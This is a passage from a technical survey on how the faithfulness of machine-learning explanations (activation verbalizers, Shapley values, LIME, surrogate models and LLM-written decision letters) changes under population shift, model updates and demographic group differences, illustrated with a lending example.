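| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Fine-tuning shifted the activations most on prompts about the behavior it had taught, and for three of the four models, reconstruction also worsened more on those prompts. A lender that updated its model and then checked the old explainer only on routine applications could therefore miss the damage. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain the loss, since Gemma-3-27B's activations shifted a lot but reconstruction worsened only a little. After heavier retraining, on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens of mostly code, Qwen2.5-Coder could no longer be read with the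 original Qwen autoencoder.

A good FVE doesn't guarantee a true description, so a better test is whether the verbalizer reports what fine-tuning added. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of the same four models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". At positions where every copy had received identical text, the unchanged verbalizer named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the word must have come from the activations. These results and the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found suggest that after a light update the lender may do better to keep its old explainer than to train a new one on the updated model.

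The lender could also give the verbalizer the difference between the new and old models' activations on the same application and ask what changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried this on three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, respectively. An AI auditor that read the verbalizer's descriptions scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 for identifying what each copy had learned. It scored 3.18 with an Activation Oracle and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The auditor often overlooked the financial advice because the descriptions tended to begin with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and mention financial advice only in passing.

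Further training on such differences helped Qwen2.5-7B more than Gemma-3-12B. On Taboo copies held out from this training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. Most of Gemma's gain came from words that the verbalizer had already named occasionally, and it still failed to find the words it had almost never found before.

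## Why faithfulness changes when the population changes

An explainer's faithfulness score depends on the mix of applicants, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose *e* explains decisions with a short list of rules that stand in for *f*, such as "refuse if the debt ratio is above 40%". The share of applicants for whom the rules and *f* give the same decision is the explainer's fidelity, which is one way to measure faithfulness. Say the rules match *f* for 99% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones. If a share *w* of applicants is self-employed, then

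overall fidelity = (1 − *w*) × 99% + *w* × 60%

Overall fidelity is 97.05% when 5% of applicants are self-employed and 79.5% when half are. The explainer is wrong about two in five self-employed people in both cases, but at launch there were too few of them to lower the score much. If the lender stopped advertising to the self-employed, the score would rise even though the explainer had not improved.

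The calculation assumes that fidelity within each group stays fixed, which is true only if new members of a group resemble the old ones. The 60% for self-employed people might be an average over equal numbers with steady incomes, at 80%, and seasonal incomes, at 40%. If those with seasonal incomes become three-quarters of the group, its fidelity falls to 50%. The lender could divide applicants into smaller groups, but it would then have fewer cases from which to estimate each group's fidelity.

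Some new applicants, such as students with no income, may belong to neither group, and the old measurements did not cover them. If students make up a fifth of applicants and the rest keep the original mix, overall fidelity could be anywhere from 77.6% to 97.6%, and only testing the explainer on students would narrow that range.

### A shift that exposes a simplified explanation

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, turns this kind of reweighting into a theorem. It compares the true relation between features and outcomes with the predictions that follow from an explanation, and it has three premises:

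- The loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, always lies between 0 and *B*.
- On the original distribution *P*, the average losses of the explanation and the true relation differ by at most ε.
- In some region *A* of the inputs, the explanation's average loss is higher than the true relation's by at least δ.

Li then builds a bad distribution by adding more inputs from *A*:

new distribution = (1 − λ) × *P* + λ × (*P* restricted to *A*)

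The explanation's excess loss is at least −ε on inputs drawn from *P* and at least δ on the added inputs. If the added inputs make up a fraction λ of the new population, the average excess loss is at least −(1 − λ)ε + λδ, which is no smaller than λδ − ε. An adversary can therefore produce an excess loss of at least Δ, for any Δ up to δ − ε, by setting λ = (Δ + ε) ÷ δ.

Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the true relation in the data, not to the model. Li generated credit scores from a known formula, trained several accurate models on them and computed Shapley values for each model. In the formula, credit utilization matters slightly more than delinquencies (25 against 24), but one neural network's Shapley values reversed the order (22.6 against 25.4). That network's explanation is less faithful by Li's definition, though it may describe the network perfectly, since the network could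 have learned a slightly different rule.

The proof also works for faithfulness to the model if *f*'s decision replaces the true outcome. In the loan example, *A* is the self-employed group, δ is 40% disagreement, and ε is the 2.95% disagreement at launch. With λ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees at least 17% disagreement, and the exact figure is 21.5%.

Li describes the required shift as modest, but the damage is proportional to the size of the shift. With λ = 0.05, disagreement in the example rises only from 2.95% to 4.8%. Li also says the shift leaves the true relation's performance unchanged, but the theorem does not prove this. It allows the true relation's loss to change by as much as λ*B*, which is at least as large as the excess loss the theorem guarantees for the explanation.

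More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that such a shift is likely. The adversary finds the explanation's errors first and then chooses a population that contains more of them. Nobody chooses real applicants to expose these errors, and a change in the economy could just as well bring fewer people from *A*. Li argues that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare or describe people who couldn't exist. The construction also reweights only inputs that *P* already contains, so it doesn't cover the students.

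Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that perform about equally well. This may reduce errors, but the theorem still applies, because the combined explanation is also a simplification and can have its own region *A*.

### The best explainer can depend on the population

Consistency and sufficiency depend on who else applies, because they compare each applicant with others who share or fit the same explanation. Whether the rules match *f* for one applicant doesn't depend on the other applicants. In the earlier table of six applicants, doubling the number of people like applicants 5 and 6 raises applicant 5's own sufficiency from 1/3 to 2/5. The lender therefore has to recompute sufficiency scores for the new population instead of reweighting the old ones.

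Dasgupta and colleagues tested how much the population matters using Adult, a dataset of census records. Their prediction model, a set of decision trees, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They randomly split the people into two populations, placing each person who earned more than $50,000 in the first with probability 0.25 and everyone else with probability 0.75. They then measured the consistency of four explainers in each population.

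All four explainers scored differently in the two populations, and the best one changed. Anchors, which gives rules such as "no capital gains and at most a high-school education", had the highest consistency in the first population, at 0.934. In the second, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored highest at 0.885. A lender that tested explainers on only one population could therefore have chosen the wrong one for the other.

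The top scores in the two populations aren't directly comparable. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so they make up roughly 90% of the first population and half of the second. If the model's predictions followed those proportions, an explainer that gave everyone the same explanation would have a consistency of about 0.82 in the first population (0.9² + 0.1²) and 0.50 in the second. The imbalance may also be why Anchors scored highest in the first population. The researchers had set it to accept rules that were right only 70% of the time, and broad rules do well when nearly everyone gets the same prediction.

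Recomputing these scores requires only new inputs and the outputs of *f* and *e*, not anyone's true income. But small samples make explainers look worse than they are, because more of the explanations occur only once. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with decision trees that served as their own explainers and so had perfect consistency. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach even 0.9. If the lender compared 50,000 old applications with 500 new ones, faithfulness could appear to fall when nothing had changed, so it should compare samples of equal size.

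### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

A change in population can also make the prediction model less accurate, and this is easy to confuse with a loss of faithfulness. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured both on the California Housing dataset. A neural network learned to predict house prices from homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and a linear model learned to imitate the network. Eshbaugh then tested both on the lowest and highest 10% of incomes. Fidelity here is

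*R*² = 1 − (average squared difference between the two models' predictions) ÷ (variance of the network's predictions)

so it is 1 when the linear model reproduces the network exactly. The last two columns give the typical error in predicting the real price.

| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Linear model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
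| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the lowest incomes, the network was almost as accurate as before, but fidelity fell by more than half. For the highest incomes, the network's error rose by nearly 80% while fidelity stayed the same. A lender would have had to monitor both the network's accuracy and fidelity to detect both problems.

The linear model predicted expensive areas better than the network did, but that doesn't make it a better explainer, because an auditor who wants to know why the network was wrong needs a description of the network's errors. Conversely, on a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear imitation had a fidelity of 0.92 but predicted the real costs worse than a linear model trained on them directly (an *R*² of 0.67 versus 0.78).

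Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity at low incomes to the network behaving less linearly there. That may be right, but *R*² can also fall because the network's predictions vary less. If the two models disagreed by the same amount and the variance of the predictions halved, *R*² would fall from 0.65 to 0.30, almost exactly the observed drop. A lender comparing fidelity between groups should report the size of the disagreement as well as *R*².

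### New inputs use different directions inside the network

For explainers that read a model's activations, Lim and colleagues measure geometrically how far new inputs move those activations from the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

To find the directions a model uses, the researchers collect many activations *h* and average the products *h* *h*ᵀ into a matrix *M*. The leading eigenvectors of *M* are the directions in which the activations are largest. The top *r* of them span what the paper calls the active subspace. The dictionary has *r* main directions of its own, and the faithfulness gap measures how far apart the two subspaces are:

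gap = ‖ Π(new) − Π(dictionary) ‖

Here Π is the matrix that projects an activation onto a subspace, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2*r*) if they are completely perpendicular.

Two bounds connect the gap to its cause and its cost. The cause is a change in the activations:

distance between old and new active subspaces ≤ (2 ÷ γ(old)) × ‖ *M*(new) − *M*(old) ‖

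where γ is the difference between the *r*-th and next eigenvalues of *M*. If the main directions clearly dominate the rest, γ is large, and a small change in the activations can rotate the subspace only slightly. The cost is the part of the new activations that the dictionary's subspace misses, beyond what the best subspace of the same size would miss:

(γ(new) ÷ 2) × gap² ≤ extra loss ≤ ((largest − smallest eigenvalue of *M*(new)) ÷ 2) × gap²

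Any gap therefore adds some loss, and the extra loss grows with the square of the gap. For example, two-dimensional activations might have an average squared size of 9 along one direction and 1 along the other. The best single direction then misses 1 unit, while a dictionary direction 30° off misses 1 + 8 × sin²30° = 3 units, an extra loss of 2. The squared gap is 2 × sin²30° = 0.5, and both bounds give 8 ÷ 2 × 0.5 = 2.

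This account fits some explainers better than others. Lim and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar but predict the output of one component of the network from its input. With *r* = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.3. For a transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the gap was 5.9 on familiar text and 9.8 on financial filings. For a sparse autoencoder, it was already 9.8 on familiar text and rose only to 11.0 on the filings, so most of that misalignment can't be due to the shift.

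### Realigning the dictionary

The correction, called the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, needs about 2,000 new inputs and no labels. It leaves the explainer's encoder unchanged, so each feature is still active on the same inputs with the same strength. It changes only the direction that each feature contributes, in two steps:

1. Compute the new active subspace and rotate the dictionary into it, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. Call the result *W*₁.
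2. Refit the dictionary *W* and a constant *b* to rebuild the new activations from the feature strengths *z*, by minimizing

average of ‖*h* − *Wz* − *b*‖² + α × (part of *W* outside the new subspace)² + β × ‖*W* − *W*₁‖²

The weights α and β limit how far the second step can undo the first. Both steps have exact solutions, so no gradient training is needed.

Faithfulness here is the drop in the predicted word's score when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by the change when every feature is removed. Values can exceed 1 because some of the remaining features lower the word's score. The table gives the results for GPT-2's transcoder on three kinds of new text. SAEBoost keeps the old explainer and trains a second one on the old one's errors.

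| Explainer | Newer web text | Financial filings | Prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Retrained from scratch | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| SAEBoost | 1.48 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Realigned | 1.49 | 1.62 | 0.96 |

Retraining took about 39 minutes and realignment took half a second, not counting the search for good settings. Realignment's advantage was smaller in other tests. For a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, retraining was marginally better on newer web text (1.681 against 1.677). On Llama-3.1-8B, realignment raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

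Closing the gap isn't enough to restore faithfulness. On the prompts that induce false answers, the first step alone reduced the gap from 7.6 to 0, but the faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step alone left a gap of 5.9 but raised the score to 0.85. The bounds concern how much of an activation the subspace can hold, but an explainer also has to combine its features correctly within that subspace.

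It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting problems caused by the shift. Realignment raised the score for GPT-2's transcoder from 1.01 to 1.11 on held-out familiar text, so some of the flaws it fixes existed before the shift. Without realignment, that transcoder scored about the same on newer web text and financial filings as on familiar text, and Pythia's scored higher on all three kinds of new text. These comparisons between familiar and new text are unreliable because deletion scores can rise on new text for reasons unrelated to the explainer, and Lim and colleagues report no random baseline. They also chose realignment's settings separately for each kind of text, partly using faithfulness scores on held-out examples, while retraining reused the original settings.

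Realignment takes few enough resources that a lender can try it whenever a new group of applicants arrives, but the lender should test the result before relying on old feature labels. A feature labelled "irregular income" would still be active on the same applications, but its effect on the decision could differ. In tests that followed features for three concepts, including nationality, the direction of a feature's effect stayed the same in 93% to 96% of cases.

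### Monitoring the explanations themselves

Since a lender learns only much later who repaid, it might look for trouble in the explanations, which are available immediately. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a detector that works as follows:

1. Compute Shapley values for old applications that *f* didn't train on, and for the new applications.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell from the Shapley values alone whether an application is old or new.
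3. Measure its AUROC on applications held out from step 2. A score well above 0.5 means the explanations have changed.

The classifier's weights also show which features changed most. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from across the United States. The explanations changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the main difference.

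The detector has two advantages over monitoring the inputs. It ignores changes in features that *f* doesn't use, because their Shapley values are zero. It can also detect when features become correlated. In a simulation with 50,000 samples, two features became slightly correlated while each kept the same distribution. Testing each feature separately showed no change, but the Shapley values had clearly changed.

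It can also find changes that don't show up in *f*'s outputs. Suppose *f* adds a risk score for debts to one for missed payments. The old applicants score between 0 and 1 for debts and between 1 and 2 for missed payments, and these ranges are swapped for the new applicants. The totals have the same distribution as before, so *f*'s risk estimates look normal, but the explanations now give much more weight to debts.

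In that example the Shapley values are exact for both groups, so the explanations changed without becoming less faithful. A perfect explainer's explanations *should* change when applicants are refused for different reasons. The detector can also miss a real loss of faithfulness. Suppose *e* gives "too much debt" as the reason for 60% of refusals in both years, but that is *f*'s actual reason for 95% of those refusals in the first year and only 50% in the second. If the explanations look the same overall, the AUROC stays near 0.5. With an amortized explainer, the explainer's own errors on unfamiliar applications could also produce a high AUROC, and the detector can't distinguish these errors from real changes in *f*'s reasons.

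Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can't find concept shift without the true outcomes, and don't claim that it predicts a fall in accuracy. *FMMO* (2026) warns that, in practice, alarms based on explanations of individual predictions may produce many false positives.

Changes in explanations can still give early warning of other problems. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) studied models that classify networks, such as patterns of transactions between accounts. The models output sets of possible answers that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. One monitor tracked whether the explainer still gave weight to the connections that had originally mattered. When those connections gradually disappeared, the monitor raised an alarm a median of 13 steps before the 90% guarantee failed.

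The monitor gave an early warning when the model could recognize a network by either of two patterns. As one pattern eroded, the model relied more on the other, so the explanations changed while the predictions were still right. This warning depended on the explainer remaining faithful. When the researchers made the background connections denser, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs. The monitor never raised an alarm, because the patterns it tracked were intact. A second monitor, which tracked how importance was spread over types of connection, detected the change.

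Stable explanations don't prove faithfulness either. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) followed a fraud detector over four later periods. More than half of the features had changed in each period, with no detectable concept shift. The general form of the explanations barely changed, with the five most important features accounting for 18% of total importance in the first period and 17% in the last. To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced those five features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. Explanations from the old detector were consistently less faithful to a retrained detector than new explanations were, and the difference didn't grow from period to period. This suggests that replacing the model reduced the old explanations' faithfulness more than the continuing drift did.

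The lender can test faithfulness as soon as new applications arrive, because the test compares *e* with *f* and doesn't depend on who repays. A random sample of 400 applications would estimate fidelity to within about 5 percentage points. But if 5% of applicants were self-employed, the sample would include only about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be more than 20 points. The lender could get better estimates by sampling a few hundred applications from each group it cares about, and could use the explanation shift detector to find groups it hadn't thought to check.

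## Explanation quality across demographic groups

A lender that samples a few hundred applications from each group gets a separate fidelity score for each one. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, summarize the differences in two ways:

maximum gap = overall fidelity − fidelity of the worst-served group

mean gap = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

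Suppose 1,000 applicants fall into three groups. The explainer's rules match *f*'s decisions for 96% of the 700 people in group A, 90% of the 200 in group B and 75% of the 100 in group C. Overall fidelity is 92.7%, which is 17.7 percentage points above group C's, so the maximum gap is 17.7 points. The three pairs of groups differ by 6, 15 and 21 points, so the mean gap is 14.

Like overall fidelity, the maximum gap depends on the mix of applicants. If the three groups become equally large, overall fidelity falls to 87% and the maximum gap shrinks to 12 points, while the mean gap stays at 14.

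Even a fidelity gap of zero can hide discrimination. Suppose *f* approves 70% of men and 50% of women, and the rules disagree with *f* on 10% of each group. If the rules only refuse men whom *f* approved and only approve women whom *f* refused, they approve 60% of both groups. Fidelity is the same for men and women, but an auditor who reads the rules will see no difference in approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the explainer misstates the difference in approval rates by the difference between the groups' average signed errors. Here those errors are −10 points for men and +10 for women, which hides the whole 20-point difference. The lender needs to check the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

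Explanations that are equally faithful can also differ between groups. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes that people with the same relevant features should get the same distribution of explanations whatever their group. If the model *f* penalizes debt more heavily for one group, a faithful explainer has to violate this standard because of a fault in *f*.

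### Gaps on four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues tested both local explainers, which explain one prediction at a time, and global ones, which approximate the whole model. The main local explainer was LIME, which builds a new surrogate, or stand-in model, for every input. To explain one refusal, LIME makes thousands of randomly altered copies of the application, runs *f* on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

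The global explainers were a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. Each was trained once, on data that the prediction model had not used. None of the models took sex or race as an input.

The table gives the gaps when the prediction model was a neural network. Each cell shows the maximum gap, then the mean gap, in percentage points.

| Dataset and groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
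|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (Adult), by sex | 6.9, 20.6 | 0.8, 2.4 | 1.1, 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 21.4, 12.2 | 13.5, 7.3 | 11.5, 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8, 1.4 | 1.2, 2.2 | 1.1, 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.9, 2.4 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9, 2.3 |

When the prediction model was a logistic regression, which is much easier for simple surrogates to imitate, no mean gap exceeded 4.5 points. The bar exam data had five racial groups instead of two, and the worst of five groups tends to look worse by chance than the worst of two, especially if some groups are small. This may account for part of the 21.4-point gap.

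The worst-served group was sometimes the majority. With two groups, the maximum gap equals the mean gap multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population. For LIME on Adult, that share is 6.9 ÷ 20.6, or about a third. Women make up about a third of Adult, so LIME reproduced predictions less accurately for men. The majority group also had the lowest fidelity in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, prediction model and global explainer.

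The size of a gap also depends on the measure. On the intensive-care data, logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, so a surrogate that always predicted survival would have agreed with it 96% of the time. The tree's mean gap between the sexes was 1.2 points when measured by agreement but 8.1 points when measured by AUROC, which depends on how the tree ranked the patients.

SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups on any dataset, but only because its scores add up to the model's output by construction. The fidelity test can't detect whether SHAP gives high scores to the wrong features. The test is also weak for LIME, because it checks only whether the surrogate matches *f* on the original input. When Balagopalan and colleagues made LIME's random changes to the input very large, fidelity rose to nearly 100%, since the original input then dominated the fit. Such a surrogate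 does little to help predict what would change *f*'s decision.

### Attempts to close the gaps

For the trees, the researchers duplicated examples from smaller groups until every group was the same size. This did not reduce the gaps on most datasets, and on the intensive-care data with logistic regression it widened them substantially. A small tree has few branches, so adding examples from a group may not help if the decisions for that group need branches the tree doesn't have.

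The Just Train Twice method fits LIME's surrogate model once, finds the altered copies of the input that the surrogate got wrong, and refits it with more weight on those. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets but made no difference on the reoffending data. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained on the Adult dataset.

Changing the prediction model had mixed results too. Balancing the groups in the network's own training data reduced LIME's maximum gap on the bar exam data from 21.4 to 12.6 points but raised the tree's from 11.5 to 17.4. Training the network to make its pass predictions more equal across races cut the tree's mean gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap measured by AUROC rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

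Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the harm from unequal explanations by simulating an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. They calculated that fidelity gaps could cause more than 200 wrong decisions a year among 60,000 law school applicants. Their assumptions are weak, because they took the officer's accuracy with good explanations from a study of beer reviews and chose the accuracy with poor explanations themselves.

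### Stability and other qualities

An explanation can match *f*'s decision and still be unreliable. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared groups on four qualities:

- fidelity: whether the top five features are the ones that matter, tested mainly by adding noise to all the others and measuring how far the prediction moves
- stability: whether slightly altered inputs get similar explanations
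- consistency: whether explaining the same input repeatedly gives similar results (a third meaning of this word, after those of Dasgupta and colleagues and of Zhao and Daumé)
- sparsity: how few features have a sizable score

If explanations are less stable for self-employed applicants, a self-employed person who corrects a small error in their application may be refused again and given a completely different reason.

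The study tested six explanation methods on data about credit, student performance and reoffending, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference; chance alone would produce about eight. Fidelity differed significantly in 13 of 54 comparisons, sparsity in 11 of 36, stability in 5 of 36 and consistency in 1 of 36. The significance tests treat five random splits of the same dataset as independent, so they probably overstate the evidence.

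The quality of SHAP's explanations, which had no gaps in the other study, differed between groups in 8 of 27 comparisons, more than for any method except Integrated Gradients (9). LIME's differed in 3. This reversal is a good reason not to choose an explainer based on one measure of fidelity. In half of the settings where groups differed, they differed in only one quality, so a lender can't judge the others by measuring one. Differences in sparsity may be harmless, because *f* may use more features for one group than for another.

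### Which changes in the data widen the gaps

Real datasets differ in too many ways to show what causes a gap in explanation quality between groups. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024). Each person had two features, *L* and *C*, and *L* was higher on average in the advantaged group. A weighted sum of the features determined whether the probability of a positive outcome was 0.1 or 0.9. The researchers trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without group membership as an input, and explained their predictions with LIME.

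One experiment tested covariate shift by removing disadvantaged people with low values of *L* from the training data, while the test data still covered the full range. As the overlap between the training and test ranges fell from 100% to 20%, the mean gap rose from 0.18 to 4.46 points for the neural network that received group membership. For the network that didn't, it rose only to 0.84. The first network could learn a separate rule for the disadvantaged group, and nothing in the training data constrained that rule at low values of *L*. The second probably had to apply what it learned from the advantaged group, whose data covered the whole range.

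In this study, concept shift means the relation between *L* and the outcome differs between groups, rather than over time. The table gives the weight of *L* in each group's sum and the mean gap for the two networks, in percentage points.

| Concept shift | Weight of *L*, advantaged | Weight of *L*, disadvantaged | Gap, group included | Gap, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.47 | 3.70 |
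| High | +0.5 | −1.5 | 5.92 | 27.63 |

Leaving out group membership made the gap much larger. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that the omission hides how important the group is to the model's predictions. The simulation's formulas support a more specific account. *L* and *C* together largely reveal which group a person belongs to, so the network could infer the group and switch between two rules. A linear surrogate fits badly near the point where the rules switch. Logistic regression's gap stayed below 0.6 points because the model was too crude to represent both groups' rules, so the small gap isn't evidence that it treated the groups fairly.

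Sample size and omitted variables mattered less. Cutting the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 50% to 5%, or leaving out a feature that affects the outcome, never produced a mean gap above 1.6 points. But the comparison depends on how strong each change was, and reversing a feature's effect is a drastic change.

The results on Adult only partly agree. The researchers restricted men's working hours in the training data and trained networks with and without gender. As the overlap rose from 20% to 100%, the gap narrowed from 4.6 to 2.9 points for one network but widened from 0.5 to 2.9 for the other. With equal numbers of men and women in training, leaving out gender reduced the mean gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, whereas leaving out group membership had increased it in the simulated concept shift.

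### What carries over to explainers trained once

LIME fits a new surrogate to *f* around each input, so it can't be out of date or short of examples from a group. The shifts in the simulation widened LIME's gaps in explanation quality between groups mainly by changing *f*, which became harder to imitate for one group. An explainer trained once has the same difficulty, and its training data may also have included few applications like the ones it has to explain. Covariate shift could therefore harm the explanations from a network like FastSHAP more than those from LIME.

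The finding about sample size is the least likely to carry over to amortized explainers, because they learn from a training population in which a group can be scarce, and LIME doesn't. The 27.63-point gap may be due more to the linear surrogate than to a weakness of explainers in general, since a network can represent curves and switches that a linear surrogate can't. Balancing the groups might also help an amortized explainer more than it helped the small trees. None of the three studies tested an amortized explainer, so a lender would have to measure the gaps in its own.

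### Letters written from feature scores

Few loan applicants can interpret a Shapley value of +0.135, so a lender might have a language model turn these values into a letter. The explanation can then be unfaithful in a second way, because the letter can describe correct values inaccurately.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on writing letters that explain unfavorable decisions. The datasets covered German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each dataset, the researchers trained a model without protected attributes, such as sex, age and race, and sampled 100 people who received an unfavorable decision. Each language model received the person's features and the three highest-ranked Shapley values, with instructions to explain the decision in at most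 250 words. Another language model then extracted the claims in each letter so the researchers could check each feature's stated value, order of importance and direction of effect.

Each letter has three versions, which disclose the person's protected attributes, withhold them, or swap them for another group's. Comparing these versions shows whether a difference comes from the group label or from the rest of the profile. The table gives the share of top features whose direction each writer reported correctly when attributes were disclosed, and the number of significant faithfulness disparities.

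| Writer | Direction correct | Faithfulness disparities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 3 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 11 |

All 19 disparities occurred in the three cheaper models. Eight appeared in direct comparisons between two groups, such as women and men. The other 11 involved the effects of withholding or swapping attributes.

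Many of the disparities arose because the model writing the explanations followed its expectations instead of the scores. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favor. GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. This error depends on the employee's experience, not their sex, but 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men.

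A short calculation shows how such an error becomes a group disparity. Suppose the writer gets the direction wrong for 95% of people with one to five years of experience and for 15% of everyone else, whatever their sex. Then

women's error rate = 0.53 × 95% + 0.47 × 15% = 57%

men's error rate = 0.26 × 95% + 0.74 × 15% = 36%

The result is a gap of 21 points, even though a woman and a man with the same record would get equally accurate letters. GPT-4o mini reported the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. This measured gap of 33 points is larger, so other feature values probably contributed.

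The swapped letters support this account. Young employees also tended to have little experience, and GPT-4o mini got the direction of their top feature right 34% of the time, compared with 67% for older employees. When the young employees were relabeled as older, its accuracy was still only 32%. Hiding protected attributes therefore can't fix the problem, and the error rate would rise if more people with little experience applied.

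The other mechanism was that the models invented a reason when the scores did not support the decision. A third of the students were assigned remedial classes even though all three of their top features counted toward passing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B often presented these strengths as weaknesses, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. This mismatch between features and decision affected 44% of students in poor health and 25% of those in good health. With attributes withheld, Ministral 14B got the direction right for 56% of features for students in poor health and 75% for those in good health.

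This mechanism may be rarer in practice. To get enough unfavorable decisions, the researchers assigned remedial classes to any student with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing. A lender that refuses only applicants with a high predicted risk would less often have to explain refusing someone whose top features were all favorable.

Models that write accurate explanations can still include different content for different groups. When the law school prompts disclosed race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision to 38% of letters to non-white applicants and 12% of letters to white applicants. These statements took up some of the 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants covered 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and 28% when it didn't. The only setup with no significant difference between groups was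 one of the two most expensive models with protected attributes withheld. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

### Explanations of decisions the model did not make

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) studied explanations that language models write without any feature scores. Each prompt described a person and stated a decision about hiring, medical triage, credit or legal risk, and the model had to justify the decision. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signaled by a name. Five models answered 80 pairs each.

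The study's measure of faithfulness compares the explanation with one the same model writes for the opposite decision:

proxy = 1 − similarity of the two explanations

A high value means the text changes a lot when the decision changes. Veldanda presents this as an exploratory measure because it can't separate sound reasoning from differences in style. A more basic problem is that the prompt supplied the decision, so the model had no decision process of its own for the explanation to reflect. In the study of letters, by contrast, the researchers could check each claim against the Shapley values.

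Veldanda found significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and the proxy. But the test checked whether the absolute difference within each pair was above zero, and almost any two texts differ in length by a few words. Comparing texts for two names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect without bias.

The signed differences are more informative. Explanations for women averaged 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims gave about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. Differences by race were small and not significant. The signed results don't include the proxy, so they can't show whether any group's explanations depended less on the decision.

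Veldanda also told the two models with the largest disparities either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain equally well for everyone. The disparity in the proxy fell by 78% to 95%, but differences in length and tone did not shrink significantly. The explanations may have begun to track the decision equally well for every group, or they may have become equally generic.

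## When the readers of explanations differ

How much an explanation helps someone predict *f* depends on who reads it, though whether it names the real cause of *f*'s decision does not. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes the reader an explicit term in the simulatability test, so the same explanation can produce different gains for different readers.

Suppose *f* refuses people only if they have high debts and have spent less than ten years in their job. A refused applicant gets a letter giving their short time in the job as the reason. The letter is true, because *f* would have approved them after ten years. A loan officer who thought *f* refused everyone with high debts learns from the letter that it approves those who have been in their job long enough. The applicant, who thought the lender approved nearly everyone, wrongly concludes that it refuses anyone with a short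 time in the job. The table shows what each would predict before and after reading the letter.

| Debts, time in job | Share of applicants | *f*'s decision | Officer's prediction | Applicant's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, short | 10% | refuse | refuse → refuse | approve → refuse |
| High, long | 10% | approve | refuse → approve | approve → approve |
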